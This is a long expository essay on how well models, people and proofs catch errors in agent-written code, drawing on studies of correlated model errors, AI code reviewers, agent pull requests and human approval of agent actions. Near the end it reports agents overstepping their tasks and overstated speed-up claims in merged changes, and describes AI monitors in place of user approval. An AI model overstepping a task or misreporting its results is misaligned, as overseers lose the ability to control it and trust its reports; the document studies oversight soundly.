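In an invented example, agents make 1,000 changes to the payment program, and 50 of them are wrong. A second model checks each change. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the agents' model, it misses 10% of the errors. If it makes many of the same mistakes, it misses 60%. A person then checks the changes it accepts and misses 40% of the remaining errors.

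| | Independent checker (misses 10%) | Checker with shared mistakes (misses 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes at the start | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Left after the second model | 5 (0.5%) | 30 (3%) |
| Left after the person | 2 (0.2%) | 12 (1.2%) |

The person is equally good at catching errors in both columns, but catches three in one and 18 in the other. A company that wants to know how much its reviewers contribute therefore has to find out how often its machines fail together. The example may overstate how many errors a person would catch, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed 61% of the faults. It also assumes that the person's mistakes are independent of the machines'.

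In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that the separately written versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that hope. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

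Each of the 27 programs was very good on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of the tests. After 200 passes, the rule of three would have given a limit of 1.5% on a program's failure rate, and all 27 were below it. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of the tests eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence. Several students had made the same mistakes in geometry. For example, more than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

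Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. That ratio is lower than the students' ratio, but it doesn't show that agents are more independent than people. Among programs in the same language, joint failures were between 17 and 155 times as common as expected by chance.

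The agents' most common mistake was also geometric. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs measured the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Students and agents also both had trouble with borderline comparisons of angles, although they made different mistakes. If some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, a human reader may have trouble where the machine did, so critics who worry about shared blind spots can't assume that people are free of them.

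Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs from the 48. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not those that most of the group shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Pato Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit with 12 mostly older or small models on 224 programming-contest problems. Letting five programs vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

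Many teams therefore have a model from one company check the work of a model from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this can achieve. If two checkers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, then the share they both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

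If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both would accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. That share would rise to 5% if the first checker accepted every false claim that the second did.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the correlation between models' errors in 15 models that judged true and false statements. By one of their methods, which reads a model's internal activity rather than its answers, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, that reduction would lower the share of false claims that both models accept from about 2.9% to 2.2%. The measured benefit was proportionally smaller. Pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family, and by a second method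 the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Part of the reason is that a checker from another family may be less accurate, which can cancel out the benefit of less correlated errors.

Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. Pato Nogueira and colleagues found nearly the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The difference may come from the task. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, and one is often more tempting than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got such a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A program can go wrong in many more ways, so the results on code are the better guide here, even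 though they come from weaker models than companies now use.

### What AI reviewers find in code

The measured accuracy of AI reviewers varies greatly with the kind of code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six current models judged short Python and Java programs, each with a written statement of what it should do. The models accepted about 1% of the programs with planted bugs. They rejected about 4% of the correct programs, or 6% when they also had to explain and fix any fault they reported. On code like this, an AI reviewer is much better than the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, who also worked on short functions, though the faults in those functions had survived an automated check.

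Results on changes to large, real projects are much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a defect someone later reported and fixed. The best reviewers found about a third of these defects, and nearly half of the most severe ones. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8%, although most of its comments were useful in other ways. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test. The projects' human reviewers had let all of these defects through, so the ones the AI reviewers found were in addition to those people had caught.

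Shen and colleagues tested whether newer models, from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 series, could catch faults that ordinary tests miss. They chose 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model could read the whole project and run its own tests. At its highest effort setting in the study, the strongest model accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes, or 45%, and rejected only two of the 35 correct ones. At low effort it accepted 67% of the wrong changes. Shen and colleagues work on a tool that makes an AI review every change before it goes in, so they had little reason to make such reviewers look bad.

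The 45% may still be too harsh, because some of the misses may have been reasonable decisions. In a later check, the strongest model itself classified 32 of the 55 wrong changes as cases where the original problem description did not require what the stricter test checked for.

When the researchers had the strongest model review 20 of the changes again, it gave the same verdict every time. With only 20 repeats, the true rate of reversed verdicts could still be as high as about 15%, but the result suggests that a second review by the same model would do little to catch the first one's mistakes. The model also seemed to have memorized how Django's own programmers solved many of these problems. In reviews that drew on those solutions, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes, compared with 46% in the rest. The problems in those reviews might have been harder, which could explain the gap. But if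 memorization caused it, a reviewer may do worse on famous public code than on a company's private payment program, and its scores on public code would then understate how well it reviews private code.

A different model helps as a reviewer only if it is good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 116 contest problems, where the reviewer could rewrite the solution but not run it. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the share of correct solutions by GPT-5.5 from 72% to 90%. GPT-5.5 reached 84% by reviewing its own work, so much of the gain came from having a second look. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it broke more than it fixed, and the share of correct ones fell from 91% to 83%. A calculation that counts only missed errors leaves out the errors a reviewer introduces.

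People and machines also comment on different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of instruction files, in which programmers tell agents how to work on a project. Formatting accounted for 19% of the machines' comments and 3% of the people's. Missing content accounted for 5% of the machines' comments and 25% of the people's. In 78% of the AI-written files that both had reviewed, people raised a concern that the machine missed. These files are prose, so the figures may not apply to code. But if code reviews follow a roughly similar pattern, adding a person to an AI reviewer will catch more than adding a second AI reviewer, even if the person misses more errors overall.

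### What a proof adds

A proof covers cases that no test will reach. Suppose the specification is that the payment program never makes two charges under one identifier, whatever requests arrive and in whatever order. Before the first request there are no charges, so the statement is true. The proof must then show that no single request can make it false. If the program has already stored the identifier, it refuses the charge. If the identifier is new, the program charges the card and stores the identifier in one step. The statement therefore remains true after any sequence of requests.

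A proof checker accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. An agent can write the proof, even if it also wrote the program. If the agent takes a wrong step because it misunderstood something, the checker rejects the proof. A second AI model reading the same argument might find the wrong step as plausible as the agent did.

People still have to trust the checker and the assumptions. The payment proof assumes that the program charges the card and stores the identifier in one step. If the database can crash between those two actions, the customer may pay twice even though the proof is valid. A compiler like Thompson's could also add a trap to a verified program. Checkers also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the proof system Lean, mentions one in Lean. The post also warns that people should run some tests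 on Lean code written by AI before they rely on it. For example, an author can use the keyword "sorry" to skip a step, or add a convenient assumption as an axiom, so someone has to check that the finished proof does neither.

Mathematics offers strong evidence that a machine checker can outdo human readers. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker treat it as a case study in the role of trust and consensus in such a large undertaking.

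In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete proof that Lean had checked. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found one of these errors in a published argument for a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proved the theorem another way.

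De Millo and colleagues argued in 1979 that a proof becomes credible when mathematicians read, discuss and reuse it. In this case that process missed a fault in the proof, which agents and a checker found in less than a month. But the mathematicians were right about the result, since the theorem is true, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Experts can often tell that a statement is true before anyone has a sound proof of it, which a proof checker cannot do.

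Nobody is likely to read 43.1 million lines, so a checked proof can be highly reliable while few people, if any, understand it. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, examined this problem in another proof that AI agents wrote in Lean. The final statement is four short lines, and a mathematician can compare it with Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute. But the intermediate results do not always match those in the papers the proof follows. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a similar mismatch between a proof in ordinary language and its Lean version. Lean confirms that the formal argument is valid, but not that it matches the argument its authors describe. Likewise, an engineer at the payments company could be certain that the program never charges one identifier twice, yet be wrong about why, even after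 reading an agent's clear explanation.

Software is also harder to specify than most theorems. Refund rules may change every quarter, whereas the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem hasn't changed for centuries. Asperti and colleagues noted that engineers have had the most success verifying compilers and parts of operating systems. In these cases, a language or a machine fixes much of what the program must do. A payments company could sensibly prove that its software follows a few permanent rules, such as the one about double charges, and rely on tests for the rest.

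### Errors in the specification

A program that refuses every payment never charges anyone twice, so it meets the specification above, and a checker would accept the proof. Someone has to notice that the specification should also require one charge for each new purchase. Even then, a parent who buys two identical tickets may get only one if the app gives both the same identifier. No proof about the payment program will reveal this problem, because the program does exactly what the specification requires.

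Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, accepted this limit of his own method, writing that "verification cannot protect against errors in the specification itself". He also expected that engineers would find some requirements too expensive to state precisely and would test them instead. He thought his basic mistake had been to set proof against testing, when both are ways of gathering evidence. At the payments company, a proof could rule out double charges in every possible sequence of requests, while a sample of real orders could turn up the identical tickets that the specification left out.

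Even a carefully revised specification can be ambiguous. Knight and Leveson rewrote theirs after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and they did not blame it for any of the faults their students' programs shared. Yet Ron and colleagues found that the same document does not say which of two methods a program should use to measure certain angles. The methods are equivalent in exact mathematics but sometimes give different answers at the limited precision the document prescribes. Some of the agents' programs failed because they used one method when the other was expected.

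If a team stops reading code, somebody still needs to read the specification, and Kaufman and Murali's experiment with assertions suggests that this is not easy either. There is less to read, since a page of rules may govern thousands of lines of code, but a mistake in the specification is more serious, because a program can pass every test and proof based on the wrong rules and still treat customers wrongly.

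## What code repositories show

The experiments on reviewers mostly used short functions, often with faults the researchers had chosen, so they leave open how much review improves software people actually use. Repositories offer some evidence because they record each change to a program, and often who commented on it before the merge and whether anyone later repaired or undid it. Researchers can compare how much review the changes got with how they turned out. This comparison is hard to interpret because teams choose which changes to review, often for reasons that also affect how many faults the code has.

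### Review and ownership before agents

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the formal inspections that IBM had introduced. A moderator, preferably from another project, led a team of about four. One member explained every piece of logic while the others looked for errors, leaving the solutions for later. Code inspections covered about 150 lines an hour, so a 300-line change would take four people two hours each, not counting preparation.

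IBM tried inspections on part of an operating system, which three programmers designed and 13 coded. In later testing, it had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than code that had gone through a walk-through, a less formal kind of review. People reviewed the code in both cases, so we can't tell from this how unreviewed code would have done. Fagan also warned that these results could not represent every situation. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a program with 4,439 statements found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of its first six months in use. That percentage doesn't count errors that nobody found.

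Review today is much lighter. Usually one or two colleagues read a change in a web tool and leave comments. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three large open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component, meaning a directory of code, they worked out what share of its changes had been reviewed and how many defects developers fixed in the six months after release. They then used regression, a statistical method, to estimate the link between the two while holding constant factors such as the component's size, complexity, earlier defects and the number of people who had worked on it.

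For version 5.0 of Qt, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component if reviewers had seen less than 60% of its changes, and at least two if they had seen less than 6%. Participation in reviews seemed to matter more. The model predicted five defects in a component whose changes had all gone through review if the author alone had approved at least 84% of them. McIntosh and colleagues rounded every fraction up, so a prediction of 4.1 defects would appear as five.

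The link between coverage and defects was significant in only two of the four releases, and in Qt it depended on the version and the method of analysis. The researchers counted post-release defects in 18% of the fully reviewed components in version 5.0, compared with 23% of the others. In version 5.1, the figures were 11% and 35%. Only the difference in 5.1 was significant in this simple comparison. In the regression, coverage made a significant difference in 5.0 but not in 5.1.

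One part of Qt shows why such results are only correlations. Nine components that handle serial ports had many defects, and reviewers had seen at most 10% of their changes. But much of that code came from an experimental area with lax rules, and its development began before Qt adopted its review tool. New, experimental code probably has more defects whether or not anyone reviews it. The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the payments company assigns two reviewers to every change to the refund rules because refunds often go wrong, but lets spelling corrections through unread. Its reviewed changes will then fail more often than its unreviewed ones.

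Who writes the code and who reviews it also seem to matter. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015) studied the same three projects and found a significant link between software quality and reviewers' knowledge of the area. *Don’t Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7. It measured the share of a component's changes made by its most active contributor and the number of minor contributors, who had each made only a few percent of the changes. Both measures were linked to faults before release and failures afterwards.

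According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), the number of minor contributors tracked failures in Windows more closely than a component's size, complexity or amount of change did, but later researchers found that ownership added little to what other measures already explained in open-source projects. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found a link between ownership and quality in Windows Vista, Eclipse and Firefox, but its strength varied.

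Ownership in these studies was probably a proxy for how well people knew the code. Agents weaken that connection. An agent that wrote 80% of the changes to the payment program would count as a strong owner, even if it started each task with no memory of the last one and nobody at the company had learned anything from its work.

Code review did more than catch defects even before agents. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Most people said they reviewed code to find defects, but the comments were less about defects than expected. Review also spread knowledge, kept team members aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. A company that counts only the defects its reviewers catch will therefore underestimate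 what it loses by removing the reviewers.

### How many agent-written changes a person reviews

Many studies of agents' pull requests use AIDev, a dataset collected from GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in AIDev's popular repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had reviews only from AI tools, so 84% showed no sign that a person had taken part. Some later papers, including Takerngsaksiri and colleagues', cite 61% as the share without human review, which is too low.

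For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full history of 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. The share of agents' merged pull requests that no human reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, while the share for people's pull requests stayed at about 14%.

Part of the gap between 84% and 12% comes from the choice of repositories. Agarwal and colleagues included only those with pull requests from both agents and people. When Duma and colleagues limited their sample similarly, the share without visible human participation fell from 84% to 70%. Time explains another part, since the newer study's rate was also above 50% when the two periods overlapped.

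Most of the remaining difference between the studies probably comes from their definitions. Duma and colleagues included unmerged pull requests, which maintainers may have ignored, while Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged ones. Duma and colleagues also treated an approval without a comment as no review. The newer study could count a pull request as reviewed by a person even if the only person involved was its author.

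*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on what counts as human review. The researchers also started from AIDev, removed the pull requests on which only bots had commented, and called the remaining 89% human-reviewed. But when they inspected 364 of the merged ones by hand, 79% had no visible exchange of feedback and no corrections by a reviewer.

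None of these researchers could see review that left no record. If an engineer read every line of a change to the payment program and merged it without commenting, Duma and colleagues would count the change as unreviewed. They would count it as reviewed by a person if another engineer typed "LGTM" ("looks good to me") without opening the file.

Agents' code may have received about as little visible review as people's code. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare the two, people took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

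Teams also seem to decide which agent-written changes need human review. Agarwal and colleagues found that among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A team that relies on tests in place of human reviewers has a reason to review the tests more carefully than the code. For other teams, reviewing tests less might be sensible, since a faulty test doesn't directly affect users.

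The median time from opening an agent's pull request to merging it also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. Reviewers could be reading more carefully, or pull requests could just be waiting longer for review. Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more changes get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

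### Who counts as the reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' code gets either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether the agent is counted as the author or as a tool. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to change the refund rules, reads the result, asks for one correction and merges it. She is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but if the agent is a tool, she is the author and has checked her own work.

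| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who used the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

These are averages across projects for the whole period, so the share with no reviewer is higher than the 12% for February 2026. If the engineer is counted as the author, 25% of agents' pull requests got independent review, compared with 48% of people's. Counting her as a reviewer instead raises the agents' share to 65%, which makes their code appear to get more scrutiny than people's.

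Neither answer is right for every purpose. The engineer didn't write the code, so she may notice a slip that its author would miss. But she wrote the instructions, and if she forgot then that parents buy identical tickets, she will probably forget it again when she reviews the code. Also, when a colleague reviews code that a person wrote, at least two people know something about it, but here only one does, and she may have read it quickly.

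The choice also matters for accountability. The payment industry's standard doesn't let authors review their own changes, so a company that relies on this engineer's reading to comply would have to argue that she isn't the author. Yet it would presumably call her responsible for the change if it failed.

Researchers often can't tell whether an agent worked alone, because many agents' pull requests appear under the account of the developer who used the agent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) therefore compares agent-written pull requests with others, without treating them as the work of agents alone. Its data run to September 2026, later than those of the other studies. It found that 6.5% of 92,042 comments people had left on agents' pull requests named something in the repository outside the change. In one such comment, on an agent's change to documentation, the reviewer pointed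 out that people more commonly used a different function, defined in a file the agent had not touched.

Such comments add knowledge of the project that the changed lines don't show. The 6.5% is probably too low, since Farrag's automatic method misses many references. The odds of such a comment were about a third higher for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, and the pattern was similar for people's pull requests. So agents may need this help no more often than people do, but reviewers were still giving it to agents in 2026.

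### Reverts, repairs and faults nobody noticed

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five agents and a human comparison group for 90 days to find out how agents' code fares after the merge. One outcome was a revert, in which a developer undoes a merged change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched overlapping data for pull requests that, within 30 days of a merge, fixed a fault the merged code had introduced.

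| Agent | Reverts within 90 days | Confirmed fixes within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Codex has the lowest rate of reverts and the highest rate of fixes. Its users may prefer asking for a quick fix to reverting a change, or the two samples may differ. Either way, a company that chose an agent by one of these rates could end up with one that does poorly on the other. The figures for Claude Code are uncertain because they rest on 267 changes for reverts and only 63 for fixes.

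People's changes had a revert rate of 11.5%. Only Codex did significantly better, and only Devin did significantly worse. But Kraishan counted a pull request as reverted if a later change to the file it had altered most had a message suggesting a revert. This method could count a revert of some other change to the same busy file, and it would miss a rewrite without such a message. The comparison also includes thousands of agents' changes from repositories with no human changes in the sample. And developers choose which tasks to give to which agent, so Codex's rate may be low partly because its work was easier.

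The results on security have similar limits. Kraishan searched the added code for suspicious patterns, such as a password written directly into the program. He found at least one in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The rate for Claude Code was 9.5%, but its typical pull request was nearly ten times as long as a person's, so there was more code in which a pattern could appear. A match doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the code, and the search can miss dangerous flaws that don't fit its patterns.

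Length also distorts his measure of churn, the amount of later work on the same code. For every 100 lines changed, the file most affected by a Claude Code pull request typically had 0.5 later changes, compared with 5.3 for a person's. The difference in length could explain nearly all of this roughly tenfold gap. If a 500-line change and a 50-line change are each followed by two more, the longer one has a tenth of the churn by this measure.

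In a tighter comparison by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, agents did worse than people. The researchers looked for later fixes that touched the same files, then used human annotators and a language model to check whether each one repaired the original change. In a sample they rechecked, 90% of the model's positive classifications were right. Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.10 to 2.39 times. These figures leave out faults that nobody noticed within a month.

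A language model's judgement needs checking. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) used a model to judge whether pull requests came with suitable tests and other evidence, and agents seemed to do better than people. But the model's verdicts agreed with human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, depending on the kind of evidence, below the 80% the researchers had required. The two human raters also agreed only weakly with each other.

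The link between review and later repairs depends on which changes are compared. Across all repositories, agents' changes that later needed a fix had spent slightly less time in review and received fewer comments, as one would expect if review prevents faults. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared changes within the same repository that touched the same number of files, the result reversed. A change with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. This is probably because reviewers say more about difficult changes, which fail more often even after review.

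Of the confirmed fixes to agents' changes, the agent that made the change opened about 70% and people opened 27%. This somewhat supports the defenders' view that software can keep working without people repairing it by hand. However, the record doesn't show who noticed the fault. If a customer complains about a double charge and an engineer tells the agent to fix it, the repair is recorded as the agent's. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that when a programmer abandons code, an experienced colleague can take it over. If an agent writes the code and makes all the repairs, there may be no such colleague.

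A merged change can also fail without anyone repairing it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied changes in which agents tried to make software faster. They ran 30 of the merged changes themselves. Eighteen delivered the improvement to the researchers' standard, three fell short of what the agent had claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that its tests did not cover.

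In one case, an agent reported that a function in a scheduling program now took 70 milliseconds instead of six seconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the new performance test, another approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after the agent had opened the pull request. Neither reported measuring the speed again. People reviewed this pull request by any of the definitions above, but they may not have checked its main claim.

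Most of this evidence comes from agents available before August 2025. The newer data from Agarwal and colleagues and from Farrag concern review, and Qi and colleagues did not compare the changes they ran with changes written by people. None of these studies shows how often code from late-2026 models fails compared with people's code. Better models should make fewer mistakes on a given task, but engineers also give them harder tasks, so the failure rate per change could rise or fall.

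### When better changes cause more failures

The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. In an invented example, engineers at the payments company used to merge 100 changes a month and revert 10% of them, or 10 changes. With agents, the company merges 300 changes a month and reverts 6%, or 18. Each change is 40% less likely to be reverted, but total reverts rise by 80%. At 300 changes a month, the revert rate would have to fall to 3.3% to keep the total at 10.

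A manager choosing between an agent and a programmer for the next task should look at the failure rate. The total number of failures matters more to the engineer on call at night, and to customers if each bad change reaches about as many of them as before. The company might still accept 18 failures if the other 282 changes bring improvements that customers want. It might even spend less time on repairs than before if agents do most of them, though that does little for a customer who was charged twice.

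The failure rate can also fall without any improvement in the software. Suppose an engineer would have written a refund feature as one pull request with one fault. An agent instead splits the feature into three pull requests, one of which contains the same fault. The failure rate drops from 100% to 33%, but customers get the same feature with the same fault.

A higher volume of changes also leaves less time to review each one. At eight minutes per change, reading 100 changes a month takes about 13 hours. If the company merges 300 a month and doesn't add reviewers, each change gets less than three minutes. If Stripe merged all of the roughly 1,300 pull requests its agents produce each week, a one-point change in the failure rate would mean about 13 more or fewer failed changes a week.

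### What would isolate the effect of human review

None of these studies isolates the effect of removing human review. Fagan mainly compared one kind of review with another, and McIntosh and colleagues relied on projects' own decisions about what to review. The studies of agents compare code by who or what wrote it, but don't control how much review it received. Even if agents' merged code were better than people's, that would not show that it doesn't need human review, because reviewers had already improved some of it. In the sample that Peralta and colleagues inspected, reviewers had asked for revisions or made corrections themselves in 15% of agents' merged changes. A study of what happened after the merge would attribute the results of those changes to the agent.

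A randomised trial could settle much of this. A company would let agents write all the changes to a program, run the same automated checks on each, and randomly assign half to human review before release. It would release the other half without review. Engineers who don't know which changes were reviewed would trace later failures to their causes. The company would need about 5,300 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 3% to 4%. At Stripe's pace, that would take about eight weeks, followed by several months of waiting for failures to appear.

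The company would learn little about rare disasters from such a trial. If one change in 10,000 sends a payroll to the wrong accounts, the company would expect about one case in the whole trial, which could fall in either group by chance. It would also be wrong to run the trial on changes that could do serious harm. For those, the company could plant known faults in a copy of the program and count how many its reviewers and its automated checks each catch. Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones, though.

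Randomising single changes would also fail to measure how review affects engineers' understanding. An engineer who reads half of the changes still learns how the program works, and she can use that knowledge when an unread change fails. The company would have to randomise whole teams, for example by having them give up review in a random order over a year. It could then test each team's understanding on a deliberately broken copy of its program.

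Repositories could provide a cheaper, weaker test. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, 34% of the repositories with agents' pull requests merged all of them without human review in May 2025, but only 13% did in February 2026. Researchers could find projects that began requiring review on a known date and compare the change in their failure rates with the change in projects whose rules stayed the same. They would need to check that both groups used similar agents, because the models were improving during those months. They would also need to find out why each project changed its rules, since a team that starts requiring review after a bad month would probably see fewer failures the next month anyway.

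## What users do and what they say

A repository can show that someone approved a change, but not how closely they reviewed it or whether they trusted the agent that wrote it. Companies that sell coding agents have more detail, because their products record when a user approves an action, refuses one or interrupts the agent. Surveys and interviews add what people say about trust. Their answers may not match their behavior, because people can rely on an agent they distrust, as Baier's customers relied on the shop.

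### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users before it ran a command or edited a file, though they could switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

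Anthropic concludes that users still supervise the agent as they gain experience, but shift to watching it and stepping in when necessary. The figures are consistent with that, but they are averages over everyone with a given amount of experience. They would look the same if half the experienced users approved everything without looking and the other half interrupted constantly. Even experienced users let 91% of turns run without interruption, and the news site The Decoder read the same data as showing that they don't intervene much more often than beginners.

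Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. People interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had enough help to continue alone. Users who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from their leaving rather than from anyone becoming more trusting.

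Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough for a person to watch. But the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. People also seem to be less involved when the work is harder. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

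On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty. But an agent that confidently misreads the refund rules will not ask about them, so a supervisor who waits for questions will not hear about the mistake.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the agent's requests for permission. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%. The agent may have been making better requests, or users may have been paying less attention, and the approval rate can't show which.

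To see why, suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 requests, 30 of them harmful. One reads every request and refuses exactly those 30, while the other refuses 30 at random without reading any.

| | Careful engineer | Inattentive engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 970 of 970 | 941 of 970 |
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

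To tell the two apart, a company has to know which requests were harmful and check whether people refused those more often than the rest. It could also record how long each request stayed on the screen and whether people later undid what they had approved.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one request on screen with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

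The testers refused more often than ordinary users, who refuse 3% of requests, so they did notice some danger, but not nearly enough to make their approval a reliable check. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding human review after the automatic check would have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point.

Fatigue explains part of the result. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, although those who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But 17% is already low, so most of the failures can't be due to a long session. Some testers may not have recognised the danger. Others may not have cared, since they were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk.

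The company used these results to justify making auto mode the default, but an experiment in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points in the same direction. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task.

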